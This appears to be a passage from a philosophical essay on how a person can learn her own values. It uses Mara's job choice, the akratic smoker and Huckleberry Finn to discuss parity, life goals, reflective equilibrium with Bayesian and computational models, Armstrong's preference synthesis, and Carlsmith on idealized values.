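Suppose Mara judges that neither job is better than the other. If they were equally good, an extra €500 a year should make the firm's offer better. But she may feel that neither is better even then. Chang concludes that such options can be comparable without being equal, and calls them "on a par". Mara can then commit herself to one of the jobs, for instance by committing to being a daughter who lives nearby, and this gives her a reason to stay that she didn't have before.

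The €500 may also make no difference because one job is better and Mara cannot tell, or because the jobs are equally good and her judgement is too rough to register the raise. In the logit model, a raise worth 0.1 units of utility would increase her chance of picking the firm from 50% to only 52.5%. She would have to make about 1,500 independent choices to estimate that chance to within 2.5 percentage points, so she could never use her record of choices to distinguish parity from noise in her judgement.

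A third explanation is that Mara's preferences are incomplete. Strohmaier and Messerli, in *Preference Change*, point out that a viewer choosing from a film streaming service is unlikely to have a ranking of every film. If the viewer settles on one, she forms a new preference, and they count this as a change in her preferences. Unlike parity, this explanation doesn't require the options themselves to compare in a special way. But it implies much the same about Mara, that some of her preferences may not exist until she makes up her mind.

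If she is sure only that she would refuse less than €50,000 and accept more than €80,000, she may not yet have a preference to discover about an offer of €65,000, however carefully she imagines both jobs. Estimating her weights more precisely would then give her an exact answer to a question she hasn't settled.

Chang lets commitments count only when other reasons run out, which answers the objection that people could create reasons for any whim. It is less clear how firmly a commitment binds. If Mara commits to staying and wants to leave a month later, she can presumably withdraw the commitment, and with it the reason to stay. Perhaps the commitment binds her only while she stands by it, which would be a problem if she needed it most when tempted to leave.

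If Chang is right, Mara should ask whether she ever committed herself to her life at home. Two women might both stay for six years, one because she had made living near her parents part of who she was, and the other because she never got round to leaving. Their choices would look the same, but only the first would have given herself a reason to stay by committing to it.

### Adopting a life goal

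People may also adopt much larger aims, around which they organise their lives. On one account, a person pursues a life goal for its own sake and strategically. She looks for better ways to achieve it, pursues it in every part of her life and tries to stay committed to it. A life plan is more limited. For example, a doctor may care a great deal about saving lives at the hospital but never ask whether another career, or donating money, would save more.

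People choose life goals much as they choose careers or even weekend trips. They imagine the alternatives side by side and keep redescribing them until one feels right. Someone deciding whether to go skiing might first think of staying at home as cosy and then as lazy, and might come to see being cold on the slopes as a chance to build resilience. She is predicting which weekend she would enjoy more, but also deciding whether comfort or adventure matters more to her.

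On this account, there may be no fact in advance about whether one of Mara's motives is a bias or a basic value. That depends partly on her other motives and the kind of person she takes herself to be. She could treat her wish to stay near her parents as timidity to overcome, or build her life around it. This freedom helps people stick to their aims when they face temptation, but it also makes rationalising easy. If Mara redescribes her options until she is comfortable with them, this may be because she has stopped thinking about what she would lose.

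Even so, the account doesn't imply that all goals are equally good, or that Mara acquires a life goal just by announcing one. She has to adopt it successfully, and people can deceive themselves about whether they have. Someone may believe she lives for others while mostly looking after her own comfort and reputation.

So Mara's record remains useful even if she decides what to value. Suppose she resolves tonight to make helping others a life goal. Her past donations of 3% and her hours at the clinic can't show that the resolution is mistaken, since she has only just made it. But if in two years she still gives 3%, has never asked which charities do the most good, and goes to the clinic only when the rota has a gap, she should doubt that she ever adopted the goal.

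## Reconciling choices with considered judgements

If Mara resolves to live for others and still gives 3% two years later, she could conclude that she is failing to live up to her values, or that she was wrong about what they are. She faces the same question whenever the weights that fit her choices conflict with what she sincerely judges important. She can't settle it by always trusting her choices or always trusting her judgement, because each is sometimes the worse guide.

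### The smoker and Huckleberry Finn

Suppose a man has smoked twenty cigarettes a day for ten years, though he believes he should stop and has tried several times. He has chosen to smoke about 73,000 times, and a random utility model fitted to those choices would imply that he values cigarettes far more than his health. Few people would accept this as an account of his values. He is acting against his own judgement about what is best, which philosophers call weakness of will, or akrasia.

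When a smoker thinks he should quit but keeps smoking, his judgement seems a better guide to his values than his smoking, because it responds to reasons. If doctors discovered that smoking was harmless, he would no longer think he should quit, whereas he craves cigarettes whatever he learns about them. Some of his other choices also support his judgement, such as throwing away a full packet or paying for a course to help him stop.

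In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck grew up believing that anyone who helps a slave escape is robbing the owner. His conscience troubles him, so he paddles off to turn Jim in. But when two men ask whether the man on the raft is white or black, he can't bring himself to tell the truth and says Jim is white. Afterwards he blames himself for being too weak to do the right thing.

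In *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett argued that in this episode Huck's sympathy for Jim was a better guide than his principles, which were bad. Bennett thought people should use their sympathies to check their principles. He didn't recommend always following sympathy, because it might stop a parent from giving a child a painful treatment.

Bennett holds that Huck acts on feeling, against every reason Huck can think of. Nomy Arpaly argues in *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) that Huck is responding to a good reason that he can't put into words. During their journey he has come to see Jim as a person much like himself, and this stops him from turning Jim in. If she is right, his lie wasn't just a lapse, and the same concern should guide him on other occasions. It does so later in the novel, when he writes a letter telling Jim's owner where to find him,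 then tears it up, although he believes he will go to hell for it.

### Wanting and valuing

In *Free Agency* (1975), the philosopher Gary Watson distinguished wanting something from valuing it. One of his examples is a squash player who, after a humiliating defeat, wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. The player sees nothing good in doing this, not even some good that is outweighed by the harm. So a person can strongly want something without valuing it at all.

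On Watson's view, a person's values are the principles and aims she would endorse when calm and honest with herself. She acts freely when they move her to act. The smoker doesn't act freely, because his cravings move him instead. Mara's estimated weights show what moves her, which may not be what she values.

Watson's account works less well for Huck, who would say even in a calm moment that decent people return runaway slaves. Watson would apparently have to treat protecting Jim as something Huck merely wants to do. In *Free Action and Free Will* (1987), Watson accepted that people can fully embrace a course of action without judging it best. But if a value has to justify a person's preferences to that person, Huck's concern for Jim isn't quite one of his values yet. It would become one if he noticed how often he acted on it and decided that his principles were wrong.

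### Reflective equilibrium as a procedure

If Huck changed his principles to fit what he felt about Jim, he would be doing something philosophers often recommend. They adjust principles and judgements about cases until the two agree, and call the result reflective equilibrium. In *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?*, Beisbart and Brun (2024) trace the method to Nelson Goodman, who used it to explain how people can justify rules of logic. According to Goodman, people give up a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls named the method and brought it into ethics to support his theory of justice.

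For Mara, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. She lists her considered judgements, which are evaluative judgements she made with care and in conditions that favour getting them right. Rawls left out judgements that people make when they are upset or frightened, or stand to gain from the answer.
2. She looks for a few principles that would explain as many of these judgements as possible.
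3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, she changes whichever she is less sure of, taking into account how much else depends on it.
4. She repeats the last two steps until she has nothing left to change.
5. In what Rawls called wide reflective equilibrium, she also compares her principles with rival ones and with the arguments for them.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, considered judgements are views a person actually holds, whether about particular cases or more general matters, while principles are candidates for summing up those views. Philosophers disagree about how strict to be in choosing which judgements to start from. The entry also describes a permissive view, on which intuitions are simply opinions and all of them may be included.

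Mara's past choices aren't judgements, but she can include them by asking whether she was right to make each one. Edelman (2021), in *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, goes further and proposes counting only choices that express a person's values. He imagines Janet, who takes a soul-crushing job because it is the only way to feed her children. If she was looking for any job that would pay, we learn more from her choice about her situation than about her values.

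One of Edelman's tests is whether someone would be glad to let a clone do the thing for her. Mara would happily have sent a clone to work at Christmas, as long as she got the overtime pay, but she wouldn't send one to have lunch with her parents. This suggests that the overtime was only a means to something else, while the lunches are part of the life she wants. But she shouldn't ignore the two Christmases altogether, since she did give up time with her parents for money. Edelman's paper is also a draft that offers little evidence for the test beyond his own experience with it.

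### Judgements as unreliable data

The third step of the procedure doesn't specify how much confidence Mara should have in a judgement when a principle contradicts it. The philosopher Nick Beckstead addresses this problem in his doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), by comparing moral theorizing to fitting a curve to unreliable data.

Suppose Mara asks herself how much extra pay a year would make up for living one, two, three, four or five hours from her parents. Her answers are €3,000, €3,000, €7,000, €7,000 and €10,000. A fourth-degree polynomial curve passes through all five points, but it predicts that she would need €38,000 at six hours. The best straight line misses her answers by up to €1,200 and predicts €11,400. If her answers are even slightly unreliable, the line is probably the better guide, because the curve bends to fit her errors.

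Beckstead compares choosing a moral theory to fitting a curve to data points, where the points are intuitions about cases and the curve is the theory. The less reliable people's intuitions are, the more they should rely on their general expectations about what a good theory looks like, and the more of those intuitions they should expect the right theory to contradict.

Bayes' rule makes this more precise. Suppose Mara is considering two principles: "stay close", which means living near her parents and spending time with them, and "provide", which means meeting their needs wherever she lives. The principles conflict in five cases, and her judgements match "stay close" in three of them. Assume that one of the principles is right, and that each judgement independently has a 70% chance of being right.

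If "stay close" is right, the chance of getting her set of answers is 0.7³ × 0.3², or 0.031. If "provide" is right, it is 0.3³ × 0.7², or 0.013. The answers favour "stay close" by 2.33 to 1. Two judgements on each side cancel out, so a 3–2 split gives only as much evidence as a single judgement.

If she had thought "provide" four times likelier before considering the cases, perhaps because it was simpler or explained more of her other duties, the odds for "stay close" are now 2.33/4, or 0.58. That gives it a probability of 0.37. She should still favour "provide", although it lost on the cases. A clearer split would have changed her mind:

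| Judgements for "stay close" | Odds in its favour from the cases | Final probability |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 2.33 | 0.37 |
| 4 of 5 | 12.7 | 0.76 |
| 5 of 5 | 69 | 0.95 |

The last row depends heavily on the assumption that her errors are independent. Suppose there is a 10% chance that all five judgements come from one feeling, such as guilt, which is right 70% of the time. Five agreeing judgements then favour "stay close" by about 7 to 1 instead of 69 to 1, and the final probability of "stay close" is 0.63. If she is certain they all come from the same feeling, they count as one judgement and the probability is 0.37 again.

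A bias in one direction can even reverse the evidence. Say guilt makes Mara side with "stay close" 90% of the time if "stay close" is right, and 50% of the time if it is wrong. Her judgements are still right 70% of the time, averaged over the two possibilities. But a 3–2 split for "stay close" now counts against it, because she would usually side with it more than three times out of five if it were right. The odds from her judgements are now 1.8³ × 0.2², or 0.23, which lowers its final probability to about 0.06.

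Shared error also helps explain why the smoker should trust his judgement and Huck should trust his choices. Nicotine dependence influenced all 73,000 choices to smoke, so they are much weaker evidence than 73,000 independent choices would be. Huck's opinions about slavery all came from the adults around him, so their consistency is little reason to believe them, whereas his concern for Jim came from knowing Jim.

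Mara can look for common causes in the same way. Fear may have influenced all her refusals, and wanting to think well of herself may have influenced all her judgements about family. If her choices and judgements have different sources of error, she can be more confident where they agree, unless she formed her judgements by looking at her choices.

### Whether the process reaches one result

The calculation compared only two principles and assumed one of them was right. Reflective equilibrium has to find principles as well as assess them, and critics have doubted that it is precise enough to reach any conclusion. To test this, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a computer model of it in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

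A simulated person starts with commitments, which are sentences she accepts, and looks for a theory, which is a consistent set of principles. The model gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

Z = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

"Account" measures how well the theory's implications match her commitments. "Systematicity" is higher when a few principles imply a lot. "Faithfulness" measures how many of her original commitments she has kept. The program finds the theory that scores best with her current commitments, then the commitments that score best with that theory, and repeats until neither changes. It always stops, because the score never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments.

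The sentences in the model are abstract, but one of the examples has a structure that fits Mara's two principles. Suppose she starts with these five judgements:

| Mara's judgement | "Stay close" | "Provide" |
|---|---|---|
| She should have lunch with her parents every Sunday | Implies it | Leaves it open |
| She should turn down the firm | Implies it | Implies the opposite |
| She should make sure her father has care if he falls ill | Implies it | Implies it |
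| She was right to work at Christmas | Implies the opposite | Implies it |
| She should save for her parents' care | Leaves it open | Implies it |

The principles are tied, since each implies three of her judgements, contradicts one and leaves one open. In the run that Beisbart and colleagues describe, the program breaks the tie at random and adopts the equivalent of "provide", along with a separate principle about Sunday lunch. It then changes her other judgements to match, so she now thinks she should take the firm's offer. Next it drops the lunch principle to simplify the theory, and finally drops her judgement about lunch too.

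If the random choice had gone the other way, the program would have ended with "stay close", and Mara would have turned the firm down, even with the same judgements and rules. If she had thought she was *wrong* to work at Christmas, that small change would have broken the tie, and the program would have ended with "stay close".

When Beisbart and colleagues ran the model from 500 random starting points, it reached the best possible score 95% of the time. When they instead varied the three weights at random in their four main examples, it did so 88% of the time. The process usually finds a very good combination, but there may be more than one, and the weights can affect which is best.

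Later work supports this picture. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, found that the model doesn't produce unique results but does increase agreement. Baumgaertner and Lassiter (2023), in *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium*, used a different model and found that communities rarely settle on a few equilibria, although every individual reaches one. Freivogel and Cacean (2024), in *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, tested four versions of the original model and concluded that their performance depends too much on the set-up to allow a general verdict.

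Mara should repeat the procedure from another principle and check whether she reaches the same result. She doesn't need to agree with anyone else about how much she values her family.

### Does reflective equilibrium only tidy prejudice?

Even if she always reached the same result, it might only be a neater version of what she already believed. In *Is Reflective Equilibrium too Conservative?*, Freivogel describes this as a longstanding objection to reflective equilibrium.

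Huck's case shows how serious the objection is. He believes that slaves are property, that stealing is wrong and that he should return Jim. These judgements fit together, but his sympathy for Jim doesn't fit with any of them. Beisbart and colleagues report that the best final states in their examples typically leave out starting commitments that are poorly connected to the rest. Rawls's conditions might exclude the sympathy even earlier, because Huck was upset when he felt it. Huck could reach equilibrium by turning Jim in with a clear conscience.

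Defenders reply that the method doesn't protect anyone's starting judgements. In the model, faithfulness to them makes up only a tenth of the score. In wide reflective equilibrium, Huck would also have to consider the principle that nobody may own another person, and explain how Jim could be property when Jim cares about his family as much as any free man does. Defenders can add that critics must rely on other judgements to call any judgement a prejudice.

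These replies show that reflective equilibrium can correct a prejudice, but not that it will. A rising score in the model means that a person's views have become more coherent without moving too far from where she started, not that they are closer to the truth. If most of her judgements share a source, she needs evidence from another source, and her own choices may supply it. Huck's choices to lie to the armed men and tear up his letter should have made him wonder whether his principles left something out.

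### Combining preferences with preferences about them

Reflective equilibrium has no obvious place for the smoker's craving, which isn't a judgement at all. Armstrong has proposed a method that includes wants of every kind, along with people's preferences about their own preferences. The Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) presents it as a way for an AI to learn what someone wants. The steps are roughly these:

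1. Collect the person's partial preferences, using one-step hypotheticals, and record how strong each one is.
2. Group similar preferences together and extend them to situations she hasn't considered. Give less weight to her preferences about extreme or unfamiliar situations.
3. Raise or lower the weights according to her preferences about her own preferences.
4. Combine everything into one utility function, usually by adding, so that conflicting preferences lead to a compromise.

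Suppose the smoker's desire for cigarettes has a weight of 6 and his desire for health a weight of 4. He also wishes he didn't want to smoke. If this wish halves the weight of his craving to 3, his desire for health outweighs it. Suppose Huck's concern for Jim has a weight of 8, his sense of duty has a weight of 4, and he wishes he weren't so soft. If the wish is weak and lowers his concern only to 6, he still protects Jim. Armstrong says that a weak preference about one's preferences need not overrule a strong love or sympathy.

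The method gives good results in both cases, but only because the numbers happen to favour them. If Huck had wished strongly enough to be rid of his sympathy, then by this method he should have betrayed Jim. Armstrong accepts this kind of result. His method corrects preferences that depend on factual mistakes, but the utility function it produces for a selfish or bigoted person will also be selfish or bigoted.

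He also admits that some of his choices are arbitrary. For example, he suggests adding up most preferences but using a smooth minimum for those about what kind of person to be. The smooth minimum depends mostly on whichever preference is least satisfied, which is meant to keep a person from losing an important part of her identity in exchange for more of something else. He chose these two ways of combining preferences because they seemed the most natural to him. He also considers it somewhat arbitrary how strong a person's preferences about the method itself must be before they change it.

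Such choices could decide which job Mara takes. When she first added up her weighted scores, the firm narrowly beat the hospital. But if she regards all three values as part of who she is and judges each job by its lowest score, the hospital comes out ahead, because its lowest score is 4 and the firm's is 2.

Armstrong hopes that different choices will lead to different but acceptable results, though he has not shown this. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which applies the method to a simple agent with contradictory preferences, suggests there may be a cleaner way to combine them. He also expects that people told "this is what you really prefer" will often say no, simply because someone else has told them.

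### What an idealized self would choose

Armstrong's method describes what a person prefers now. Many philosophers instead define a person's values as what she would want if she knew more and reasoned better. Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, sees the appeal of this view, which explains how people can be wrong about their own values. The smoker's idealized self would want him to stop. If Huck had heard the arguments against slavery and thought them through, he would be glad he had lied.

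Carlsmith objects that a person can be idealized in many ways, which may give different answers. He imagines a novel that turns most of its readers into egoists, though it contains no false statements or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would change her too. Her idealized self would value only her own good if she had read the novel, but would otherwise value other people's good as well. After reading it, the altruist would believe that it had corrected her values, but her belief wouldn't show that it had.

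The order of her experiences might also matter. Suppose one version of Mara spends a year in the city and then a year nursing her father, and another does the same things in the opposite order. Both end up with the same information, but the first may have built a life in the city that she wants to return to, while the second may never have wanted to settle there.

Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the right idealization and finds problems with each:

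- Mara could give her idealized self all the facts. But facts alone may not tell her how to resolve a conflict between money and family. Someone who knew everything would also need a mind so unlike hers that she might not understand what it wanted.

- She could use whatever way of reflecting she now prefers. But she may be torn about that too, or prefer a bad one, such as avoiding any book that might upset her.

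- She could use the way of reflecting that her idealized self would prefer. This is circular, and almost any process could pass the test, since even a brainwashed person may be grateful for the brainwashing.

One reply is that the different idealized selves might agree. Carlsmith thinks they could agree about a good deal, even if not about everything. It is hard to imagine a plausible version of the smoker who would want to keep his addiction, or a plausible version of Mara who would never want to see her parents again. But reasonable versions of Mara might still differ about how much salary should make up for six hours' distance.

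Carlsmith concludes that people should treat their idealized selves as advisers. He mentions a friend who was distressed that his idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend is free to reject that self and the process that produced it. Mara can likewise ask what she would think after a year in the city and after a year of nursing her father. If she would turn the firm down in both cases, she has a good reason to turn it down now. If the answers differ, she will have to decide which to trust.
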